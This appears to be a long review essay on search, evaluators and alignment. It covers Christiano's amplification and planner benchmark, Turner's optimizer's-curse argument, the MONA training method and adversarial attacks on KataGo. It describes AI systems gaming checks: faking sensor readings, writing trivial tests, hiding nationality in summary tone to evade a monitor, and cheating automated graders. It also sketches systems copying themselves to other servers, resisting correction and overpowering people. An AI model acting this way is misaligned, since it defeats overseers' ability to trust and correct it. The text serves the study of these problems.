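The same difficulty can arise in a tree search. If the branches are independent, each worker needs only its own position and can pass a single result up the tree. But a discovery in one branch may change how promising another looks, and the workers then need a way to share information across branches. AlphaGo avoids this because it trains its network only between games. A better program might improve its evaluations during the search for a move, and the commenter did not see how separate short-lived workers could do that.

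Christiano's answer was to spread the state over many workers, so that nobody has to absorb all of it. He said it was an open question whether this works. A worker who needs to know what happened in another branch can have the whole search of that branch repeated. This is very wasteful, but Christiano intends only the distilled model to be competitive, and training never runs the full amplified process. If each question splits into ten at each of ten levels, the bottom level has ten billion questions, but a training step handles only one question and its ten subquestions, which the current model answers.

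Suppose the notes on a project fill 1,000 pages, and 100 workers hold ten pages each. A question about a single page is easy to answer, but a discovery may require combining facts held by two workers, and there are 4,950 pairs to try. For three workers, there are 161,700 combinations. A scientist who has digested all 1,000 pages may see the connection at once, while the team has to search for it and the distilled model has to learn which workers to bring together. Spreading the state across workers therefore replaces the memory problem with another search, and the doubts about learned shortcuts apply to that search too.

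Christiano asked for an example of scientific understanding that nobody could divide among short-lived workers. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested calculus. Christiano replied that anything people can formalise is easy to pass around, and that intuition mainly gets a person to the same results faster than the formal steps would. Amplification should be good at this, because the team can work through the formal steps and the model can learn to skip them. The argument is convincing for calculus, which students learn from textbooks, but less so for a sense of which experiment deserves a year's work. Experienced scientists can't formalise that sense, and the results that would train it arrive slowly.

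Christiano acknowledged that formal steps also bring back Yudkowsky's worry that the workers may be unable to tell what their own computation is optimising for.

### From finding a solution to judging one

In Christiano's view, search reduces finding a good solution to securely evaluating whether a solution is good. The candidates can come from anywhere, even random guessing, but the search will select whichever one the evaluator rates highest.

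Suppose one candidate in a million is harmful but fools the evaluator into giving it the highest score of all. If a developer picks a candidate at random, the chance of getting one of these is one in a million. If a search goes through ten million candidates, the chance that at least one of them is among the candidates is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

On average, ten candidates will fool the evaluator, and the search will choose one of them. To keep the risk below 1%, no more than about one candidate in a billion could be able to fool the evaluator. So an evaluator that is safe for everyday use can be useless for a large search.

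AlphaGo Zero largely avoids this problem because someone eventually wins each simulated game, even if both sides play badly. A commenter made this point under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, and Christiano agreed that the program is better grounded than iterated amplification in general.

Reducing the number of calls a search uses does not make it safer. The 20-bit search uses only about 1,024 calls, but the string it returns has been selected from more than a million. By the tenth round, the team is in effect choosing from 10³⁰ candidates. Christiano felt quite unsafe assuming that 10³⁰ random questions would include no attack on a careful human. A learned shortcut leads the search to high scores, so it will lead to candidates that fool the evaluator if those score highest. The strings in this example pose no such danger as long as F captures everything the team wants from them.

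Testing gives little reassurance for searches of this size. At the rate that Christiano assumes in *universality and security amplification*, ten people could make up about two million queries a year. If one in a million fools the evaluator, they have an 86% chance of finding at least one such query. If they find none, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 in a million. A search over ten million candidates, which a computer might run in an afternoon, could then still contain 15 that fool the evaluator.

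Developers can also limit the search. Saunders suggested that human creativity is fairly safe because people's habits of thought steer them towards useful and harmless ideas, and because people give up after a limited amount of thinking. An amplified team could stop early too and use whatever habits people can describe, but its solutions would be worse. In the example above, a search over 1,000 candidates has only a 0.1% chance of including one that fools the evaluator.

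How much quality is lost by limiting the search depends on how the quality of candidates varies. If it follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates is on average about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of ten million is about 5.3 better. A rival who runs the larger search and can reliably recognise quality therefore gets a considerably better result. Wei Dai expected a gap of this kind. He thought developers could train a reinforcement learner in a series of increasingly complex virtual environments, where it would develop its own search habits without such a limit.

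The commenter who raised the problem of wide state preferred guided search to brute force, partly for safety. A guided search can assess safety as it goes, so it is less likely to consider dangerous solutions. This helps if the guide detects danger better than the final evaluator does. A guide trained on that evaluator's scores will probably miss the same dangers.

Christiano was more hopeful about using a larger evaluator. The evaluator can be much larger than the search, so a team could use a million calls to judge each candidate, then use distillation to make such judgments with less compute. This should catch flaws that a reader would notice after enough thought. It does not help with a candidate that misleads every copy of the model in the same way, so the approach relies on security amplification for those cases. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker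 judge, is another way to strengthen the evaluator.

### Proofs and plans

In some fields the evaluator is already secure enough for almost any search. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of where the proof came from. If an untrusted search produces ten million attempts and only one is free of errors, the checker accepts that one and rejects the rest. A search could fool the checker only by finding a bug in it, and the part that has to be free of bugs can be small enough for experts to examine closely.

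People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Otherwise, a search could return a correct proof of a slightly different and much easier theorem. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and people can read it before the search begins.

A search for a proof also has little opportunity to do harm. In the comments under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Christiano raises a doubt about correct answers chosen by an adversary. That doubt matters for something like a staff timetable, because people act on its details. A theorem may also have many proofs, but someone who only wants to know whether it is true can ignore their details. Wei Dai's example of breaking encryption is similar, because the solver has no choice of answers if only one key decrypts the message.

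A human who judges a plan has none of these protections. Suppose a city asks for a plan to reduce traffic deaths. No formal statement captures everything the city cares about, the consequences lie years ahead, and the plan is written to impress its reader. If a careful review takes ten hours, reviewing ten million plans would take about 50,000 working years. A model trained on a small sample of human reviews would therefore have to do nearly all the scoring, and the search would find plans that score well because of mistakes by the model or the reviewers.

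A rival has the same problem if it wants a plan that reduces deaths. But it may be satisfied with a plan that wins the contract, in which case a persuasive but bad plan succeeds. In mathematics, a careful developer can search as widely as a careless one and discard whatever fails the check, so caution is only a slight disadvantage. In planning, the careful developer has to search less or put more resources into evaluation.

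### A perfect search box

Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* removes the question of how good the search is. Imagine a box, Opt, that takes a scoring program U and returns the n-bit string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = the x that maximises U(x)

To search over n-bit inputs, the box, Opt, needs only n times the computation of a single evaluation. For 20 bits, that is equivalent to 20 evaluations instead of 1,048,576. Such a box is unlikely to exist, but it lets us describe a rival simply. A developer records data from many sensors, including a reward signal, and uses Opt to find a program M that predicts the data. The developer then uses Opt again to find a policy that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. The resulting agent may gain influence very effectively, and it has a strong incentive to take control of its own reward signal.

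Christiano asks whether someone could use the same box to build an aligned agent that is just as capable. Ideally the extra cost would become negligible for complex models, and at worst it should be a constant factor. Iterated amplification doesn't fit well, because it trains a long series of models and each would need its own call to the box, while the rival makes only two. Christiano noted one exception. If copies of a model half as long can oversee each new model, the total length is

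n + n/2 + n/4 + … < 2n

and the series costs at most twice as much as its last member. He thought it more likely that a solution would avoid amplification altogether. His own idea was to search for a policy that answers questions using everything the rival's policy knows, including what it knows about gaining influence. He hoped that such a policy would be only slightly more complicated than the rival's.

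Developers could also use the box for safety, by searching for an input on which a finished policy behaves badly and refusing to run the policy if they find one. A commenter pointed out that they could not search directly for the policy with the best worst case, because the program they gave the box would itself have to use the box. But checking a finished policy could at least make sure that the worst outcome is a system that does nothing.

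This works only if a program can recognise bad behaviour. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write such a program, particularly for a policy that behaves well whenever it might be tested. Christiano hoped that Opt could supply the test. He also argued that developers who can't tell whether a model is behaving badly on a particular input have a problem even without such a policy, because they can't score ordinary behaviour properly during training either. Searching for flaws in a policy therefore requires a secure evaluator, just as searching for solutions does.

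Christiano thought it would be only slightly bad news for machine learning if nobody could align the box. Ordinary training is a local search that changes a model a little at a time. The current model can help judge the next change, so amplification is possible without a separate call to the box for every model. But he also said that a single training step is very similar to generating several options and keeping the best. He wrote that it would be surprising if people could align training but not that simple kind of search, though the long sequence of small steps might help.

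## Planning when the system is in use

In 2018 Christiano also described a rival that developers could build from known methods, unlike the imaginary one with a perfect search box. He uses this unaligned design as a benchmark that a safe AI should come close to matching. The searches inside amplification happen during training, whereas the benchmark system also plans while it is in use.

### A planner with a learned reward

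The developers train three components side by side:

- A world model predicts what the system will observe, given the actions it takes.
- A reward function scores sequences of actions and predicted observations. People rate the sequences that look most promising to the system, and the function learns to predict their ratings.
- A policy and a value function learn from MCTS, roughly as in AlphaZero.

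When the system is in use, MCTS uses the policy and value function as in AlphaZero, while the world model predicts the outcome of each action and the reward function scores the predicted outcomes. In Go, the rules determine outcomes and scores, but here both come from trained networks, which can be wrong. Christiano thought it plausible that, with very powerful networks, such a system could decisively outcompete humans.

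### How the benchmark fails

Once the system plans much better than people do, people can no longer follow the reasons for its individual actions and can rate a plan only by whether its predicted observations look good. For example, a system that runs a city's water supply might observe test results, meter readings and customer reports. Clean water would produce good test results, but so would moving a sensor next to a tank of purified water. Christiano argues that changing the state of the world is much harder than changing what reaches the sensors, so faking the readings will often be the easier way to get a high score.

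Raters could mark down any plan that interferes with a sensor, if they noticed. But the system might cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, or copy itself to another server and arrange the corruption from there later. People would find such schemes very hard to detect even if the planner were no smarter than they are. The search would also favour undetected tampering, because it scores so well.

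Christiano considered two other things that people could reward, and thought both unworkable. The first is plans that keep humans in control. But a rater sees only whether people appear to be in control, not whether their information is accurate or whether the system really follows their instructions. Raters could look further ahead, to when people try to use their control, and check whether they get what they want. That leads to the second option, rating how good the outcome is. Raters would then have to judge the whole world, far in the future, from what they can see on a screen.

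The learned reward function also makes mistakes that its raters would not. It may match their ratings on every sequence they have seen and still give a terrible outcome a very high score, because the training data contained nothing like it. The system needs a lot of control over its surroundings to produce the strangest observations, so the errors it can reach will tend to be ones that involve having gained influence. Developers can collect ratings for the cases they catch and retrain the function. But if the function is hard to fix, each correction may only make the remaining errors harder to reach, until the system can reach one only by overpowering people.

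Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee that the policy and value function pursue the right goal, because many different networks would earn equally good ratings in training. Christiano expects them to start with a jumble of rules of thumb that happen to correlate with high ratings. As the ratings become more exacting, a network's goals can shift toward helping people, or it can keep its other goals and learn that it has to please people to achieve them. The two kinds of network behave alike until the inputs change. Their behavior can diverge gradually, as AI systems gain influence and meet unfamiliar situations, or suddenly, when an attacker chooses inputs that make it diverge. Many systems could then fail together, and a compromised system might attack others, much as a computer virus spreads.

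### Conditions for a safe version

Christiano's safe version keeps the planner but trains its parts using an amplified overseer instead of unaided raters. Developers also try to make the networks reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They can train the networks on inputs chosen to make them fail, mathematically verify properties of their behaviour, and use tools that show what a network is computing.

Whether this version is competitive with the benchmark comes down to three conditions:

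1. The overseer is capable enough to recognise and reward any useful behaviour that the benchmark would learn.
2. The networks lose little ability when developers make them reliable.
3. Amplification and the extra training add little to the total cost.

Safety depends on three more, all of which refer to "bad" behaviour. Christiano had not settled on a definition of "bad", but his leading candidate was incorrigible behaviour, such as resisting correction.

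1. Amplification does not introduce bad behaviour that the original model lacked.
2. The policy and value function do not behave badly on any input, including those chosen by an attacker.
3. The reward function never scores an action higher because it is bad.

The reward function needs its own condition only because the system plans when it is in use. If developers released the policy alone, the reward function would have no effect after training, and any bad habit the policy had learned from it would already violate the condition on the policy. With MCTS running, the reward function affects every decision and can override a well-behaved policy, just as AlphaGo Zero's search can promote the move its network ranked lowest. A policy that gives a harmful action a probability of 1% offers little protection if that action has the highest score and the search runs long enough to find it.

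This condition can hold even if the reward function makes many mistakes, as long as they don't cause the search to select for concealment. Say the water system compares 1,000 plans, ten of which conceal a leak. If concealment has no effect on the scores, the winning plan has a 1% chance of concealing a leak. If concealment makes the predicted readings look better and raises the scores of those ten plans above the rest, the winning plan is certain to conceal one.

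The condition is much harder to meet when bad behaviour is useful. A plan that skips repairs saves money, and a reward function that rewards savings will score it higher unless it detects the harm and subtracts at least as much. The overseer therefore has to understand the plan well enough to know where the savings came from, which the unaided raters could not do.

### Tree search and longer thought

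Christiano nevertheless hoped that some ways of making a policy stronger would be safer than others. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he wrote that MCTS aimed at a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but that letting a policy "think longer" might. When a commenter asked how he knew this about MCTS, another replied that MCTS maximises a given function, and that optimising an imperfect function strongly enough does not preserve alignment.

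A policy can think longer without using a fixed function of this kind. If it in some sense "wants" to be aligned, it can use the extra time to find a better plan for the water supply, notice that the plan would dry out a wetland, and ask whether people object. Christiano hoped that such a policy would become smarter and more aligned with more time to think.

The starting policy matters less when the goal comes from outside the policy than when a policy thinks longer and judges the results itself. AlphaGo Zero begins with random play and still becomes an excellent player, because the rules supply the goal. With a slightly wrong goal, the same procedure would become excellent at the wrong thing, however harmless its first policy was. When a policy thinks longer, its own judgment remains the standard throughout, so its initial intentions can survive, whether good or bad.

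However, search and thought are not cleanly distinct. Someone who thinks longer about a plan usually lists alternatives, imagines the results and picks one, which is a small search with their own judgment as the evaluator. Thinking can also turn into a search for a fixed target without anyone intending it, as when one copy of a model describes the user's values and another works out which behaviour is best according to them. Search can depend on thought too, since the safe version of the benchmark runs MCTS on scores from an overseer that may have thought for a long time.

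The more useful questions seem to be whether the process can still revise its target and how many options it compares before it does. An AI that considers five plans and then reconsiders what its user wanted is probably safer than one that scores ten million simulations with last month's reward function. But this is a difference of degree, and Christiano said only that thinking longer "might" work.

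### Turner's argument against searching for high ratings

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against designing agents that try to find plans an evaluator rates highly. He gave the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who values hard work, or one who values doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, they behave alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that her ratings go up when he spends time near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. If he became superintelligent, he would look for the argument or string of symbols that makes her give the highest possible rating. The first boy has no reason to look for this, because it would not help him work hard.

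The argument rests on the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of any search to favour options that the evaluator overrates. Turner accepts that this does little harm when a person chooses among three research projects, but it becomes disastrous when a powerful agent searches every possible sequence of actions. He thinks a better evaluator does not solve the problem. Even if amplified humans studied each plan for 5,000 years, some sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them write down an enormous number as its score.

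Turner also thinks that simple goals do not help. An agent that searches for the plan rated best for planting flowers will exploit its evaluator just as an agent with a more complicated goal would. He does not accept the usual reply that plans are easier to evaluate than to produce, because although this may be true of honest plans, it is not true of plans designed to deceive the particular evaluator judging them.

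The benchmark is close to the kind of agent Turner criticises, since MCTS looks for the sequence of actions that the learned reward function scores highest. Real tree searches do not examine every plan, but this weakens the argument only a little, because a search guided towards high scores is also guided towards plans that the evaluator overrates.

Turner criticises how the finished agent makes decisions, and does not object to using an evaluator during training to instil good values. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this only moves the problem into training. Suppose people reward an AI for making diamonds and once mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing. The AI may learn to value plans that produce pictures of diamonds, and it will then pursue them as effectively as the agent Turner criticises pursues high ratings. Shah also denied that considering only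 two or three plans makes an agent safe, because something must have selected those plans from all the others. An evaluator only has to be good enough that the particular agent using it cannot exploit its errors.

Turner answered that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster. An agent that values diamonds wants to avoid mistakes about what a diamond is, while one that values high ratings wants to find such mistakes. Shah was not convinced, and imagined a diamond-making AI that looks for more efficient methods and keeps finding ones that leave impurities in the stones. It has to decide each time whether the result still counts as a diamond, so its search for efficiency also tests the weak points in its concept of a diamond.

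Another commenter thought Turner's argument was really against evaluators that are simple, never updated, unable to penalise suspicious-looking plans, and applied to an enormous range of options. This reading seems fair, and it narrows the disagreement. Turner makes a strong case against unlimited search with a fixed evaluator. Shah's point about training still holds, because people have to judge behaviour correctly to instil good values.

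The exchange does not settle whether Turner's preferred agent would be competitive, because an agent that considers only three sensible plans has the same disadvantage as any other agent with limited search.

### MONA: leaving foresight to the overseer

Developers could also limit how far ahead an AI learns to optimise. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this, called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for something its designers would not want by taking several steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might move a sensor to get better readings next month.

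In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and v(s′) is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on. Good readings next month therefore count in favour of moving the sensor today. MONA removes the second term and replaces it with a judgment by the overseer:

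rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The immediate reward is now rᴵ, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what happens. Moving the sensor now earns approval only if the overseer can see a good reason for it. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer in advance. The overseer does not have to recognise the trick, because later rewards no longer reinforce it.

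Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified causal model, that such an agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is.

The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program could pass them. MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step with the program's later success. Gemini earned a lower measured reward with MONA, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

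In another environment, the model summarised an invented loan application and then approved or rejected it using only the summary. The applications were designed so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still scored nearly perfectly, because it learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and described the same figures doubtfully when the applicant was English. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

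The environment closest to planning was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent is supposed to deliver one box, but it can block the camera and deliver two. The researchers computed the agent's behaviour with value iteration, which finds the best actions over a chosen number of future steps. An agent that optimised one step ahead, with good approval from the overseer, delivered one box. When it optimised enough steps ahead, it blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, it did well without cheating at some planning depth, so planning depth can be adjusted, at least in a world this small.

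### What the overseer may know

MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In one experiment in the loan environment, each summary's approval depended on how well an unchanging copy of the model made decisions from it. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this helped the copy score well.

A prediction market could cause the same problem less visibly. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the summary would earn a high reward, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why the reward would be high. In a 2025 interview on AXRP, the host Daniel Filan and David Lindner, one of the researchers, worked out that the danger arises when the overseer can predict the high reward but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward will not approve the trick, and neither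 will one who foresees both the reward and the method.

Lindner thought this middle case was unlikely when a person simply thinks the action through. It seems likelier in Filan's example of an AI that sets up another optimiser, such as a company or a computer program. The overseer may be confident that the optimiser will meet its target without knowing how. The same applies to an agent that writes its own planner. Approving the planner because its target sounds right reintroduces outcome-based reward, so the overseer would have to examine how the planner is likely to reach that target.

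### The cost in performance

MONA gives up strategies that work but that no overseer could have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would struggle to learn such a move. Filan thought the example overstated how much MONA gives up, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He added that some other strange moves by Go programs make sense to people who look about ten moves ahead.

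How much an agent can gain depends on its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's value function, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It makes a one-step improvement on each of the expert's decisions, which exact imitation would not. If the approval equals a perfect player's value function, MONA finds the best possible policy. Filan suggested measuring the gap between these cases by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's value function and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

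Lindner expected the results to be useful even if they fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning at its best. He finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to write one, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. But he noted that collecting approval is expensive. A rival with a reliable reward, such as wins at Go, has little reason to train on approval instead. If the reward is easy to exploit, as in the programming environment, a rival that trains on it may end up with a worse product than the cautious developer.

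In a post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah stress that the method offers no guarantees. The path that looks best at each step might lead to a harmful trick by chance, or an agent with goals of its own might reason its way to one. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming environment, for example, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test.

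MONA changes what training rewards, so it does not control a search that developers add after training. If they ran MCTS on a MONA-trained policy and scored the outcomes with a learned reward function, the search would again favour moving the sensor today for better readings next month. To keep MONA's benefit, the planner would have to rank its next steps by the overseer's approval or look only a few steps ahead, and either restriction would weaken it somewhat.

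### Follow-up work in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and Shah wrote at the time that there was little serious reward hacking. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), AI agents now often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, and they reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This cheating makes the problem more urgent, though some of it consists of writing the expected answers into a program, a single-step trick in MONA's terms, which MONA cannot prevent.

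Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer is a trained model. In the original MONA team's published data, a neural network trained on the box-pushing task with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. When trained using MONA with exact approval, the network never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. The best of the resulting agents also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

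Heath points out that the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might become competent, or it might learn to exploit the classifiers.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a program called GEPA to improve the written instructions that a language model receives, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. When the reward had loopholes, the improved instructions described in plain language how to exploit them. Deleting those passages before use made the model behave better and kept its legitimate gains. The method doesn't limit how far ahead the model can learn to plan, so it might give up less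 performance than MONA. But it requires someone to recognise a harmful strategy when they read it, and MONA was designed for cases in which nobody can.

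## Experiments on search, strength and resistance to attack

Christiano's safe planner needs networks that behave acceptably on every input, including those an attacker chooses. The planner must also be about as strong as a rival's. Researchers have measured both properties in game-playing programs, and more recently have tested whether language models become harder to attack when they reason for longer.

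### How much search adds to a trained network

The best-known measurement of how much search adds to playing strength comes from AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a larger version of the program for 40 days and entered it in a tournament both with and without tree search. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, at five seconds per move, and 3,055 when the network alone always played its most probable move. A 200-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 75%. A lead of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000, although nobody can measure so large a gap directly.

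Without search, the trained network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015 and had a rating of 3,144. Adding search made the new network far stronger, so a developer who leaves search out may only ever catch up with rivals' earlier systems.

The gap is smaller in chess, at least with a modest amount of search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a single network to reproduce the results of a search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would take about 8,900 days to compute one after another. A network with 270 million parameters, trained to predict these estimates, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people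 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

It did less well against other programs. The table shows ratings from a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero used 400 iterations of MCTS per move when they searched.

| Program | Policy alone | Value estimates alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
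| Stockfish 16, and the network trained on its estimates | – | 2,299 | 2,711 |

The trained network is 412 points behind the engine it learned from, which means an expected score of about 8% against it. Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling the size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap might take a better design or better training, not just a larger network.

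The table probably understates what search contributes. A program that uses only value estimates still evaluates the result of every legal move and picks the best, which is a search one move deep. Only the programs in the first column do no search. Leela's policy is 566 points weaker than the full program and would score about 4% against it.

Networks without search have continued to improve. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela network whose policy alone plays at grandmaster level and won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. Some of what such networks learn is hard to find by search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position that the weaker side can defend forever. A 30-move search finds only that nothing has happened yet, but the network identifies the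 draw. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These ratings aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings.

### Paying for strength in training or in use

A developer who wants to avoid search during use could try to compensate with more training. Jones (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021) measured how much training this takes in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how many positions they searched per move, from one to 512. On the largest board, ten times as much training made up for cutting the computation per move to about a fifteenth.

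Suppose a rival spends $1 million on training and $15 on computation for each decision. At this exchange rate, a developer could match it by spending $10 million on training and $1 per decision, and the developer's total cost would be lower after about 640,000 decisions. A learning-only system could therefore be competitive for a business that makes many decisions but far too expensive for one that makes few.

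Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training, because a search improves only the decision at hand while training has to improve decisions across all positions. The trade between training and search also has a limit, since a program cannot search fewer than one position. Hex has very simple rules, and an existing program already plays perfectly on a 9×9 board, so the networks had a limited amount to learn. Every network also used tree search during training. The experiment therefore supports leaving search out of the finished system, as distillation does, but it did not test leaving search out of training as well.

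Hex also gives a rough idea of how much an alignment overhead would reduce a developer's chance of winning. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Christiano pointed out to Jones that a very simple model gives the same result. In it, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If a developer needs ten times as much compute as a rival to perform equally well, and both have the same amount of compute, the developer wins one contest in 11 in this model. That is a large disadvantage, but a developer 2,000 rating points behind would have almost no chance of winning.

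### Attacks on KataGo

A program that is strong against ordinary opponents may still be vulnerable to attackers. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, much like AlphaGo Zero, and it is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could make only legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not learn from the games.

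The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, then passed as well and won. It won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. A small amount of search fixed this weakness. With 16 visits per move (a visit is one iteration of the tree search), KataGo lost only 8% of games even to a version of the attacker that could predict its search exactly, and with 32 visits the attack stopped working. The mistake is one move from the end of the game, so even a small search reaches a finished game, where the rules determine the winner.

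Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker. This one builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones now form a ring, and KataGo fails to notice that the attacker is about to capture all of them. The attacker wins far less often once KataGo has enormous amounts of search, but it still wins most games:

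| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the true value of the last figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits and was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. It loses to amateur Go players. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

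### Why more search helps only partly

KataGo's network is badly wrong about these rings. For most of a losing game, it estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture. The tree search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so it makes the same error wherever it stops before the capture.

For example, suppose KataGo's search evaluates a careless move by visiting 1,010 of the positions that could follow. In 1,000 of them, the ring is still on the board, and the network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 99%. In the other ten, the attacker has captured the ring and the estimate is close to zero. The average is still 98%, so if a defensive move averages 97%, KataGo will play the careless one. Averaging removes errors that differ from one position to the next, but this error is the same in nearly all of them. Voting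 among copies of a model fails for the same reason when an input fools every copy.

More search helps because more visits reach the capture. Once they do, the search concentrates on the attacker's best line and the average falls. But the amount of search needed grows steeply with the number of moves before the capture. If a search follows three plausible moves at each turn, there are 6,561 lines of eight moves and 531,441 lines of 12 moves, so setting the trap four moves earlier gives the defender 81 times as many lines to search. The network can also rate the dangerous line as so unlikely that the search hardly visits it. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attacks on Go programs, suggested this explanation for some of the later attacks.

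Wang and colleagues checked that more search improves KataGo's judgment, since the attacker's win rate could also fall because it predicts a deeper search less accurately or because KataGo happens to build fewer rings. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the attacker and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten. It found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

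The attacker also adapted to deeper search. After training against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits per move, it set traps in which the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the early version. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

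This makes exact rules less reassuring, because they can correct the value function only on positions that come up in training, and a ring of this kind may hardly ever come up in self-play. A planner with perfect final scores can still have a blind spot in its value function, and in most real tasks the final scores are imperfect too.

### Three attempts at a defence

Go players can easily recognise and avoid the trap, so it seems a superhuman program should be able to learn to do the same. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways of teaching this, and judges each defence by training a new attacker against the defended program.

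| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| A different kind of network | – | 78% | 467% |

In the first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained rings. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker reliably, but after further training the attackers found slightly different rings that worked. Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but a smaller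 share when KataGo searched more deeply.

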